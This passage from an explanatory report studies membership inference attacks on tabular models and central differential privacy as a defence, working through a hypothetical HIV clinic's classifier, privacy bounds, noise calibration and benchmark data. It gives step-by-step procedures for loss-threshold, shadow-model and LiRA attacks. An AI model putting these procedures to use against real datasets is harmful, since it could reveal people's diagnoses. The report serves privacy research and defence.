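# Central differential privacy as a defence against membership inference on tabular data: protection gained and accuracy lost

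## Membership inference and central differential privacy

A membership inference attack is an attempt to guess, from a trained model or its outputs, whether a particular record was in the model's training data. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change the result of a computation, usually met by adding random noise. In the central form, a trusted party holds the raw records, computes on them and adds the noise. The noise makes membership harder to guess but reduces the model's accuracy.

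Suppose an HIV clinic uses its records on 400 patients to train a classifier that predicts, from age, blood counts and medication, which patients will need a hospital bed within a year. The clinic keeps the records private but publishes the classifier for other clinics to use. Every record belongs to someone with HIV, so anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was among the 400 learns the neighbour's diagnosis. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) gives nearly the same example, a model built from the records of patients with an infectious disease.

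Membership does not always reveal so much. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) point out that it matters when the record holds something confidential that the attacker did not already know, or when the whole dataset comes from a sensitive setting such as an addiction programme. They conclude that these attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions. The clinic is a sensitive setting, so it is close to the worst case. Even there, the attacker must already know a good deal about the neighbour, because the usual attacks start from the full record and test only whether it was in the table.

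### The membership game

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) defined membership inference as a game with fixed rules, much as cryptographers do when they define the security of a cipher.

1. A referee draws a set of records from some population and trains a model on them.
2. The referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the referee picks a record at random from the training set. On tails, the referee draws a fresh record from the same population.
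3. The attacker receives that record, including its true label, and access to the model. The attacker also knows the size of the training set and what the population looks like.
4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member".

A fair coin flip decides whether the record was in the training data. The record comes from the same population either way, so an attacker without the model can do no better than 50%. Any success above that comes from the model.

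Small changes to the rules of the game change what it measures. If the referee picks the record at random, the game measures average risk, and Salem and colleagues warn that outliers can face a much higher risk. If the attacker picks the record, it measures worst-case risk. The result also depends on the attacker's access. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, while a white-box attacker has the model's internals. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained model that takes a labelled table as input and predicts new rows without further training. Because the pretrained part never changes, *TabPATE* (2026) redefines a member as a record in that input table.

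### Scoring the attacker

Suppose the attacker plays this game 200 times against the clinic's model, with 100 members and 100 non-members. Each time, the attacker looks only at the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the record's true label. The counts below are invented.

| Confidence in the true label | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.99 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 50 | 29 |
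| 0.50 to 0.90 | 30 | 40 |
| below 0.50 | 10 | 30 |

If the attacker answers "member" whenever the confidence is above 0.90, it correctly identifies 60 of the 100 members, a true positive rate (TPR) of 60%, and wrongly labels 30 of the 100 non-members as members, a false positive rate (FPR) of 30%. *Attack accuracy* is the share of correct guesses when members and non-members are equally common, here (60 + 70)/200, or 65%. *Advantage* is TPR minus FPR, here 0.30. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and an advantage of 0. Advantage equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so the two measures carry the same information.

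Both depend on the attacker's threshold. Plotting TPR against FPR as the threshold goes from strict to loose gives the ROC curve. The area under that curve, the *attack AUC*, is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting half. For this table it is 0.69, compared with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect attack.

*TPR at 1% FPR* is the share of members the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Here, a threshold of 0.99 gives that FPR, and the attacker identifies 10% of members, compared with 1% by chance.

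In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that attacks should be judged by their true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time on anybody, but only the first is useful to an attacker. They also describe a real attack on an image classifier, which answers "member" when the model's error on an image is low. The attack reached 60% accuracy and was good at identifying non-members, but it was useless for identifying members. Even among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where its answers should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

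Outside the game there is no fair coin, and members are usually rare. Jebreel and colleagues therefore look at precision, the chance that an accusation is correct, given the share *p* of members among the people the attacker might test:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

With *p* at 10%, the clinic's attacker has a precision of 18% at the loose threshold and 53% at the strict one. Jebreel and colleagues call an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95%, so this one fails their standard. A neighbour flagged at the strict threshold might still be worried, because their estimated chance of being on the clinic's list has risen from 10% to 53%.

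In a small table with only 100 non-members, a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to a single person, so one unusual record can change the result substantially.

### Why models leak

Training optimises a model only for its error on the training records. A flexible model trained on few records learns their random quirks along with the general pattern, so it tends to assign the right label to a training record with more confidence than to a similar record it has not seen. The attacker in the table above exploited this overfitting.

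Yeom and colleagues showed that the advantage of a very simple attacker, who answers "member" whenever the model predicts the label correctly, equals the gap between training and test accuracy. If the model is right on 95% of its training rows and 80% of new ones, the attacker's TPR is 95%, the FPR is 80% and the advantage is 0.15. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that small hospital cohorts tend to increase memorisation, so the clinic's model is likely to have a wide gap.

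A model with a small generalisation gap can still leak membership. Yeom and colleagues also built a training procedure whose models generalise almost as well as normally trained ones but let anyone with a secret key infer membership nearly perfectly. That case is contrived. A more ordinary problem is that a few unusual rows can be exposed even when the average risk looks low. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) reports record-level attacks on two tabular foundation models, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, using a maternal health dataset, in which the most exposed rows were highly vulnerable.

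### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy does not try to list attacks and block them. It constrains the procedure that produces the model, so that the result would have been nearly as likely without any given person's record. Call the procedure M. It takes a table and returns something partly random, such as a noisy count or a set of model weights. Two tables D and D′ are *neighbours* if they differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

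Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from M's own randomness, so the guarantee needs no assumption about the data. It holds even against an attacker who knows every record in the table but one. The *privacy budget*, ε, limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. The limit is a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, and it needs to stay well below one over the number of records. For example, a procedure that publishes the full file of one randomly chosen patient out of 400 satisfies the formula with ε = 0 and δ = 1/400, even though it reveals everything in that patient's file.

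"Differ in one record" has two common readings, which Bernau (2022) compares in *Improved Usability of Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*. Either one table has an extra record, or one record has a different value. Changing a value amounts to removing a record and adding another, so a guarantee of ε under the add-or-remove reading may be only 2ε under the replacement reading. The protection also depends on what counts as a record, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses naming the unit of protection. If a patient has three admissions, each in its own row, a row-level guarantee of ε (with δ = 0) protects the patient only at 3ε.

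A clinic wants to publish how many of its patients carry a drug-resistant strain, and the true number is 130. Removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, and this largest possible change is the *sensitivity* of the computation. The clinic adds noise to the count from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and has exponentially shrinking tails. The scale of the distribution is the sensitivity divided by ε. The same rule covers any numerical release, and *Subgraph Counting with Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) has the general statement in an appendix.

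Suppose ε = 1 and the published figure is 131.4. An attacker who knows everyone's status except the neighbour's knows that the true count is either 129 or 130. The probability density of an output is proportional to e^(−ε × distance from the true count). The figure is 2.4 from 129 and 1.4 from 130, so its density is e^1, or about 2.7, times as high if the true count is 130. No other figure could give a higher ratio, because no number can be more than 1 closer to 130 than to 129. This maximum is the limit of e^ε that the definition sets when δ = 0.

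The average error in a count is 1/ε, which is one patient at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 0.1, regardless of how many patients there are. An error of ten is about 8% of a count of 130 but 77% of a count of 13. This is the basic reason why small tables lose more accuracy at the same ε.

Training releases many numbers, so it usually uses Gaussian noise, which requires a δ above zero. In return, the noise scales with the Euclidean length of the change one record can cause, which is often far smaller than the sum of the absolute changes to each number. For ε below 1, Bernau gives the sufficient standard deviation as the sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), divided by ε. DP-SGD, the standard private training method, adds Gaussian noise at every step.

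Two properties make the definition practical. The first is *post-processing*, which means that no computation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the raw data again. Outsiders can therefore query a privately trained model any number of times. An attacker's guess in the membership game is also post-processing of the model, so ε limits the advantage of every attacker, including future ones. The second property is *composition*, which means that when several releases use the same table, the total ε and δ are at most the sums of their individual values.

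Differential privacy limits only what can be learned from a person's inclusion in the data. If a clinic's model shows that patients with a certain blood count usually end up in hospital, anyone who knows a patient's blood count can infer that the patient is likely to end up there too, even if that patient never visited the clinic.

### Central and local

In *central differential privacy*, the setup assumed so far, patients give their true records to a trusted party, here the clinic, which adds noise during the computation or just before publication. This does not protect the stored table. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, states that differential privacy gives no protection if someone hacks the server, because it covers only the output.

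*Local differential privacy* needs no trusted party, because each person randomises their own record before anyone collects it. In the oldest scheme, randomised response, a patient answering a yes/no question flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the patient flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A patient whose true answer is yes therefore says yes with probability 3/4, and one whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The collector can still estimate the number of true yeses by doubling the count of "yes" answers and subtracting half the number of respondents.

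Local differential privacy loses a lot of accuracy. With 400 patients, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 17, compared with about 1.3 if a trusted clinic adds Laplace noise at the same ε. With 40,000 patients, the local standard deviation grows to 173 because every patient adds noise, while the central one stays at 1.3 because the clinic adds noise only once. Local schemes therefore need far more people to give useful results, and, according to the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*, practical local schemes often use a high ε to compensate.

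Central and local defences can't be ranked by their ε's, because the two ε's limit different things. Central ε limits how much one record can shift a result computed from the whole table, while local ε limits how much a person's data can shift the report they submit. Local ε also adds up across columns, so 100 yes/no answers, each randomised at ε = ln 3, come to an ε of about 110 per person, which would be worthless as a central guarantee. Yet a model fitted to thousands of these randomised rows may depend only slightly on any one of them. Bernau attacked neural networks trained both ways and found that small central ε and large local ε gave similar membership risks. The central version suits the clinic, which already has its patients' charts.

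### What the noise costs

*Utility* means accuracy on records outside the training data, measured as the share that a model labels correctly. This report compares the utility of an *undefended model*, trained without differential privacy, with that of a *defended model* of the same kind trained with it. Accuracy on the training records would be the wrong measure, because one effect of the noise is to stop the model fitting those records so closely.

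Plain accuracy can make a useless model look good when one class dominates. If 90% of the clinic's patients never need a bed, a model that always predicts "no" scores 90%. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies within each class, is 50%. Small tables also leave few rows to test on. At 80% accuracy on 100 test rows, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a single run is not enough to distinguish a defence that lowers accuracy by two points from one that doesn't lower it at all.

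## How much protection a given ε guarantees

The clinic's patients care about what an attacker can find out, which is easy to connect to the output probabilities in the definition of differential privacy. Any attack, however elaborate, ends in a rule that labels some outputs of the training procedure "member" and the rest "non-member". The definition covers every set of outputs, including the set labelled "member".

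### From the definition to error rates

Let D be the clinic's table without the neighbour's record and D′ the same table with it, and let S be the set of outputs on which the attacker answers "member". The attacker's false positive rate is Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and the true positive rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of members the attacker misses, which is 1 − TPR. The definition holds for neighbouring tables in either order, so

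TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Writing TPR as 1 − FNR turns this into

FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ

The mirror image comes from the outputs outside S. They have probability 1 − FPR without the neighbour's record and FNR with it. Putting D on the left this time gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ, or

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ

At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker cannot both miss few members and wrongly flag few non-members. An attacker who misses only 10% of members must wrongly flag at least 73% of non-members, and one who never flags a non-member must miss practically every member.

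*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the same short derivation. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) adds the converse, that if every possible attack on every pair of neighbouring tables satisfies both inequalities, the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private. The two bounds on error rates are therefore equivalent to the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

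### Ceilings for each ε

Adding the two inequalities gives (1 + e^ε)(FPR + FNR) ≥ 2(1 − δ). Attack accuracy is 1 − (FPR + FNR)/2, so

attack accuracy ≤ (e^ε + δ) / (1 + e^ε)

which is e^ε/(1 + e^ε) when δ is tiny. Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum (2021), in *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference*, take the same step and state the result as a minimum error rate. At a fixed FPR, the TPR can be no higher than the smaller of e^ε · FPR + δ and 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR). These are the ceilings when δ is small enough to ignore:

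| ε | Attack accuracy at most | Advantage at most | TPR at 1% FPR at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.987 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9993 | 99.97% |

The permitted TPR in the last column rises steeply between ε = 2 and ε = 5, multiplying by 2.7 with each extra unit of ε. It reaches 20% at ε = 3 and 55% at ε = 4, and from about ε = 4.6 the guarantee barely limits the TPR. The invented attacker on the clinic's undefended model found 10% of members at a 1% FPR, which would be impossible at any ε below 2.3.

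Yeom and colleagues proved an earlier and looser limit, an advantage of at most e^ε − 1. At ε = 0.1 this limit is 0.105, about twice the figure in the table. At ε = 0.69 it reaches 1, the largest possible advantage, so it rules out nothing at higher ε. The limit is loose because the end of the proof replaces one of the attacker's error rates with 1, and an attacker with that error rate has no advantage.

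No one can improve the upper bound of e^ε/(1 + e^ε) on an attacker's accuracy without further assumptions. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (Izzo, Yoon et al., 2022) gives an example with a population of two records, one of which is the training set. The procedure outputs the true training record with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the other record otherwise. An attacker who always believes the output is therefore right with that probability. This is randomised response again, which gives truthful answers 75% of the time at ε = ln 3.

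The definition of ε also has to match the membership inference game. In the game of Yeom and colleagues, the training set always has the same size, so the relevant ε is the one for replacing a record. A model with an ε of 1 for adding or removing a record may therefore have only the protection in the row for ε = 2.

### Ceilings for each μ

A single (ε, δ) pair is a poor description of a model trained with Gaussian noise, because the model satisfies a whole family of pairs, with a larger δ for every smaller ε. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) analyse an image classifier trained with DP-SGD. Its full set of guarantees caps the TPR at 61% when the FPR is 10%, whereas its ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone caps it only at 99.95%. Gomez and colleagues also warn against comparing ε values quoted at different δ values, since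 a model with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

*Gaussian differential privacy* replaces the pair (ε, δ) with one number, μ. A procedure satisfies it if telling whether a record was in the table is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or μ. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a result of sensitivity Δ gives μ = Δ/σ. The combined μ of several releases is the square root of the sum of their squared μ's, so releases with μ = 0.24 and μ = 0.32 have a combined μ of 0.4.

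The ceilings follow from the two bell curves, centred at 0 and μ. The best guess is "member" whenever the draw lies above the midpoint, μ/2, which is right with probability Φ(μ/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The attack AUC is the chance that a draw from the curve at μ exceeds a draw from the curve at 0. The difference between two such draws has mean μ and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is at most Φ(μ/√2). *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* uses this ceiling in its audit. The TPR at a given FPR is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ).

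| μ | Attack accuracy at most | Attack AUC at most | TPR at 1% FPR at most | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.0% | 0.53 | 1.3% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.0% | 0.57 | 1.9% | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 57.9% | 0.61 | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 0.76 | 9.2% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 0.92 | 37.2% | 10 |

In the row for μ = 1, an ε of 4.4 on its own would allow an attack accuracy of up to 98.8%, but the true maximum is 69.1%. The same model also satisfies ε = 0 with δ = 0.38, which is useless as a formal guarantee but determines the maximum accuracy.

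A μ guarantee offers less protection at low false positive rates (FPRs). Under an ε guarantee with δ = 0, the true positive rate (TPR) is at most e^ε times the FPR. Under μ, the maximum ratio of TPR to FPR keeps growing as the FPR falls. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, tabulate this ratio for μ = 1 as 9 at an FPR of 1% and 55 at an FPR of one in 100,000. The μ that matches ε = 1 therefore falls from 0.4 at an FPR of 1% to 0.23 at one in 100,000. They recommend μ = ε/5 for general use and μ = ε/3 where low-probability events can be ignored. Both rules start from an ε with δ = 0 and don't apply to an (ε, δ) pair already computed for a model.

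### When members are rare

Attack accuracy assumes a 50% chance of membership before the attack, but an attacker may start out thinking that a neighbour is unlikely to be a patient in the training data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of the model's probability with the record to its probability without it. With δ = 0, this ratio is at most e^ε. At ε = 1, for example, a 1% chance of membership can rise to at most about 2.7%.

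| ε | A 1% prior rises to at most | A 10% prior rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 45.1% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 94.3% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 99.7% |

*Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) proves this bound for an attack's precision, and *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) proves it for the best possible attacker's estimate. In the clinic example, being flagged at the strict threshold raised a neighbour's estimated chance of membership from 10% to 53%. At ε = 1, no attack could raise it above 23%. At ε = 5 the limit is 94%, just under the 95% precision that Jebreel and colleagues require of a reliable attack, but an increase from 10% to 94% still leaves the neighbour with little protection.

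With a positive δ, the limit holds almost always instead of always. An attacker who answers "member" only on very rare outputs that strongly indicate membership can be right every time, but finds at most a share δ of members. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) states that the limit holds with probability 1 − δ over the trained model. This slightly overstates the protection, because at μ = 1 the chance of a model that breaks the limit for ε = 4.4 is about five in 100,000, while δ is one in 100,000.

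All of this assumes that the neighbour's membership tells the attacker nothing about the other records. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) gives its bounds only for independently drawn records. If the clinic always enrols couples together, for example, the tables with and without the neighbour differ by two rows, the neighbour's and their partner's, so a row-level ε of 1 gives the neighbour only the protection of ε = 2.

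Differential privacy does not hide the general patterns in a model, and these can be evidence of membership. In an example from Izzo and colleagues, researchers fit a regression of blood pressure on biomarkers using only people with one chronic disease. A person whose readings match the published coefficients is therefore more likely to have the disease and to be in the data.

### Why real attacks fall short of the ceiling

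At ε = 8, the ceiling in the first table allows a nearly perfect attack, yet published attacks on models with an ε that large often do little better than guessing. The gap arises because the guarantee covers the worst possible dataset and an attacker who knows every record but one. Liu and colleagues stress that the ceiling is not loose, and audits with a strong enough attacker come close to it.

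The clinic's count of patients with a resistant strain shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Suppose the clinic publishes the exact count, 130, without adding noise. An attacker who knows everyone else's status can work out the neighbour's, so the release does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. Another attacker knows only that about a third of such patients carry the strain. To this attacker, the count could easily have been ten higher or lower, so one patient more or less makes little difference. If the neighbour is known to carry the strain, this attacker's best guess about whether the neighbour was counted is right about 52% of the time.

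*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines *practical membership privacy*, which assumes an attacker who knows a parent set of 2n records, such as all the patients in a region, and knows that the training set is a random half of it. The definition resembles differential privacy, but it compares the output distribution averaged over all training sets that contain a record with the average over all those that don't, and it applies to one particular parent set. A procedure's practical ε is never larger than its ordinary ε, and it caps this weaker attacker's accuracy by the same formula, e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

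The practical ε can be far smaller than the ordinary one. Lowy and colleagues study the exponential mechanism, which privately picks one item from a list and is exponentially more likely to pick better items. For some parent sets, its practical ε is one seventy-fifth of its ordinary ε. An ordinary ε of 7.5, which allows an attack accuracy of 99.9% in the worst case, then corresponds to a practical ε of 0.1, which allows 52.5%.

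One simulation by Lowy and colleagues, which picks a central point for six one-dimensional records, separates the two causes. The ordinary ε is about 28.5. Counting only tables that could come from this parent set lowers it to 5, because the data are much milder than the worst case. The attacker's uncertainty about the other records lowers it further, to about 2.14. They call that a meaningful guarantee, but it still allows the attacker an accuracy of 89%.

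Outliers widen the gap between the two attackers. In another simulation with six records, two of which were made 100 times larger, an ordinary ε of 10 corresponded to a practical ε of 0.123, because only the all-knowing attacker could exploit the outliers.

The argument explains why weak attackers fail at large ε, but the clinic cannot use it to adjust its own ε. The ratio has to be computed for each procedure and each parent set, and the simulations test the exponential mechanism and Gaussian noise, not DP-SGD. Exact computation for the exponential mechanism takes time exponential in n, so those simulations stop at six records. Lowy and colleagues expect smaller ratios for larger tables, but they did not show this for the exponential mechanism. Their simulations with Gaussian noise use 100 records, but only to publish an average. They set δ at 0.01, which is one over the number of records,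 and at that level a procedure could publish one patient's whole file and still satisfy the privacy definition.

The extra protection from an attacker's uncertainty also depends on the attacker staying uncertain. If the clinic publishes an exact count before and after the neighbour moves away, anyone can undo this protection by subtracting one count from the other. Lowy and colleagues say this is why practical guarantees, unlike ordinary ones, do not add up over successive releases, and they advise against substituting them for differential privacy. They also construct a procedure on which the uncertain attacker never exceeds 67%, although it has no finite ε. For a small clinic, the ordinary ε is the safer number, since a nurse or a partner hospital may know most of the patient list.

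### Choosing the noise from a tolerated attack

Practitioners usually set the noise by first choosing an ε, by convention between 2 and 10, and a δ below one over the number of records. Software finds the noise that meets the pair, and they then convert the pair into an attack risk. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts with the attack risk, for example a maximum TPR at a 1% FPR. For a trial noise level, the algorithm computes the distribution of the likelihood ratio with and without the record, and from that the highest TPR any attacker could reach. A binary search then finds the smallest noise that meets the target, which takes about a minute for a DP-SGD run of 10,000 steps.

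Using the Gaussian curve directly reduces the noise needed even for a single count. Suppose the clinic adds Gaussian noise to the number of patients with the resistant strain and wants no attacker to find more than 5% of members at a 1% FPR. If it calculates the noise through ε, it needs e^ε to be at most 5, so ε = 1.6, which at δ = 10⁻⁵ requires a standard deviation of 2.4 patients. If it uses the Gaussian curve directly, it needs μ = 0.68, which requires a standard deviation of 1.5 patients. Both calculations guarantee the clinic's 5% limit, but the one through ε requires 65% more noise.

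In the simulations by Kulynych and colleagues, the direct route cut the noise by up to half for a given risk. It also raised the accuracy of a small language model (GPT-2), fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, by 18 percentage points at one setting. That result is for text and does not predict the gain on a table of 400 patients.

Setting a target for advantage alone reduces the noise most, by up to a factor of 3.5 in simulations by Kulynych and colleagues, but it gives weaker protection at low FPRs. With a maximum advantage of 0.5, the TPR at a 10% FPR can be up to 30 percentage points higher than under the standard method, although the difference is smaller for Gaussian noise. Kulynych and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the TPR at a chosen low FPR. They keep the standard method, with δ far below one over the number of records, for unusual procedures that occasionally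 publish a record outright, which DP-SGD does not do.

Later work has made the calculation almost free for one common form of training. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, consider DP-SGD in which every pass through the data, called an epoch, sends each record to one randomly chosen step. With M steps per epoch, E epochs and noise multiplier σ (the noise standard deviation in units of the cap on one record's gradient), they prove that

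attack accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/4 · √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1)

Everything on the right-hand side is known before training, so the clinic can solve for σ. With 400 patients in batches of about 40, M is 10. For 20 epochs and a tolerated attack accuracy of 60%, the formula gives σ ≈ 3.7. An exact calculation takes seconds and needed 13% to 20% less noise than the formula in the paper's main experiments. The accuracy of the paper's attacks on trained models stayed below the bound.

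This formula targets accuracy, so the warning about advantage applies to it too. The clinic should also check the TPR at a low FPR before settling on σ. The choice of an acceptable TPR, and of the FPR at which to measure it, is a matter of judgment. Kulynych and colleagues leave open whether a conventional threshold such as a 5% FPR would satisfy data protection law.

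## Attacking the model before any noise is added

The clinic cannot tell how much protection noise adds, or how much accuracy it removes, without an undefended model for comparison. If that model has been trained carelessly and has memorised its training rows, noise will sharply reduce the attacker's success, but so would better training, and the comparison will overstate the benefit of noise.

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 61 pairs of attack and dataset to see how often published attacks are tested on a sensible model. They could calculate the gap between training and test accuracy for 37 pairs, and it exceeded 10 percentage points in 27 of them. On Purchase-100, the most common tabular benchmark in their review, the attacked models were 73% to 83% accurate on new records, compared with 90% for the best published model. The clinic's baseline should be a model it would deploy, with settings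 chosen for accuracy on new records and the same architecture as the defended model.

### The benchmark tables

| Table | Rows | Features | Classes | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 197,324 | 600 | 100 | a shopper's buying style |
| Texas-100 | 67,330 | 6,170 | 100 | the main procedure in a hospital stay |
| Adult | 48,842 | 14 | 2 | whether someone earns over $50,000 |
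| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | whether a borrower is a good risk |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 2 | whether a patient has diabetes |
| Blood Transfusion | 748 | 4 | 2 | whether a past donor gives blood again |

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) prepared the two large benchmarks for *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, the paper that brought these attacks to machine learning. Each row of Purchase-100 records which of 600 products one shopper bought in a year. Its labels are 100 buying styles found by clustering the rows, so they add no information beyond the features. Texas-100 is closer to the clinic's case because its rows are hospital stays from 2006 to 2009, with thousands of yes/no columns for diagnoses, causes of injury and details such as age.

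Adult comes from census data. The three small tables are on OpenML, a public repository, and *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) gives their sizes. Half of Diabetes is 384 rows, about as many as the clinic has.

### Who counts as a member

Shokri and colleagues drew 10,000 rows at random to train the attacked model and a separate 10,000 to test it. The training rows are the members and the test rows are the non-members.

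Those 10,000 training rows are only 5% of Purchase-100, mainly because the attacker needs data too. Most attacks train shadow models, which imitate the attacked model and need training and test rows of their own. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 60,000 of the 67,330 rows in Texas-100: 15,000 for training, 15,000 for testing and 30,000 for the attacker.

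Jebreel and colleagues object that holding back so much data causes overfitting that a real company would avoid by training on everything it has. This is a fair complaint about Purchase-100, but it has less force for a clinic that has only 400 records in total. Training sizes also vary between studies, from 10,000 to about 33,000 Purchase rows, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

The non-members have to come from the same source as the members. If the members were the clinic's patients from 2024 and the non-members its patients from 2025, an attack could score well by detecting a change in medication rather than membership. Wang and colleagues note that this flaw has inflated results for language models, where the non-members were often texts written after the training data cutoff.

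### Guessing from the label and the loss

The simplest attacker answers "member" whenever the model gets a record's label right. If the clinic's model is right on 90% of its training rows and 76% of new ones, the attack's false positive rate is 76% and its advantage is 0.90 − 0.76 = 0.14. On equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is (90 + 24)/200, or 57%.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal ran this attack on a Purchase-100 network with 99.8% training accuracy and 80.9% test accuracy. The formula gives an attack accuracy of 59.5%, which matches their result. A more sophisticated attack should do better on average, since the two accuracies alone are enough to reach this figure. However, the attacker can't make the rule stricter, and its false positive rate of 76% is too high to identify any particular person as a member.

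A threshold on the *loss* fixes that. A record's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its true label, so it is 0.01 at 99% confidence, 0.69 at 50% and 2.3 at 10%. Training lowers the loss on the training rows, so the attacker answers "member" if a record's loss falls below a cut-off. Yeom and colleagues use the average training loss as the cut-off, but the attacker can lower it to label fewer people as members. Low loss means high confidence in the true label, so this is the attacker from the clinic's confidence table.

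Because some classes are harder than others, Song and Mittal set a separate cut-off for each class, chosen with one shadow model. This raised attack accuracy on an undefended Texas-100 model from 64.7% to 67.8%. On Purchase-100, the same attack reached 67.1%, compared with 59.5% from labels alone.

The loss threshold is still poor at identifying members, as Carlini and colleagues found. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025), it identified at most 0.05% of members on four image benchmarks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where blind guessing would have identified 0.1%. The non-members with the lowest loss are easy records, which the model would get right whether or not it had trained on them.

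### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues replaced the hand-made rule with one learned from examples. The attacker cannot see who was in the clinic's table, but can build similar models and know who was in the tables used to train them.

1. The attacker collects records that resemble the clinic's, for example from another hospital.
2. The attacker trains several shadow models on random parts of them, with the same kind of algorithm as the clinic's.
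3. Each shadow model predicts its own training rows, which the attacker labels "in", and an equal number of rows it has never seen, labelled "out".
4. For each class, the attacker trains a small classifier to tell "in" predictions from "out" predictions.
5. The attacker queries the clinic's model with the neighbour's record and feeds the predicted probabilities to the classifier for the neighbour's class.

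Shokri and colleagues used 20 shadow models for Purchase and 10 for Texas. Their attack's median precision across classes was 94% against a Purchase-100 model built with Google's prediction service, where it identified nearly every member, and 74% against one built with Amazon's default settings. On Texas-100, Jebreel and colleagues reported 69% precision and a true positive rate of 86%, which implies a false positive rate of about 39%. At these rates, precision falls to 20% if only 10% of the people the attacker might test are members.

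The attacker's data are the weak point in step 1. Shokri and colleagues showed that the attacker does not always need real records. Training on inputs that the model classifies with high confidence, found by searching, still gave 90% against the Google model. But imperfect data can also reduce the attack to chance. *Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in heterogeneous-data setups* (2025) compares two ways of constructing mismatched data for tabular attacks. One led to an attack accuracy of 90% and the other to 50%.

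### LiRA

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), also from Carlini and colleagues, compares how confident the model would be about a record if it had trained on it with how confident it would be if it had not.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the neighbour's record in the training set and half without.
2. For each one, the attacker computes a score for the record. In the version Du and colleagues use, this is the log of the probability of the true label minus the log of the highest probability of any wrong label. With two classes and 98% confidence, it is ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9.
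3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the "in" scores and another to the "out" scores.
4. The attacker computes the same score on the clinic's model and divides the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve. A large ratio means "member".

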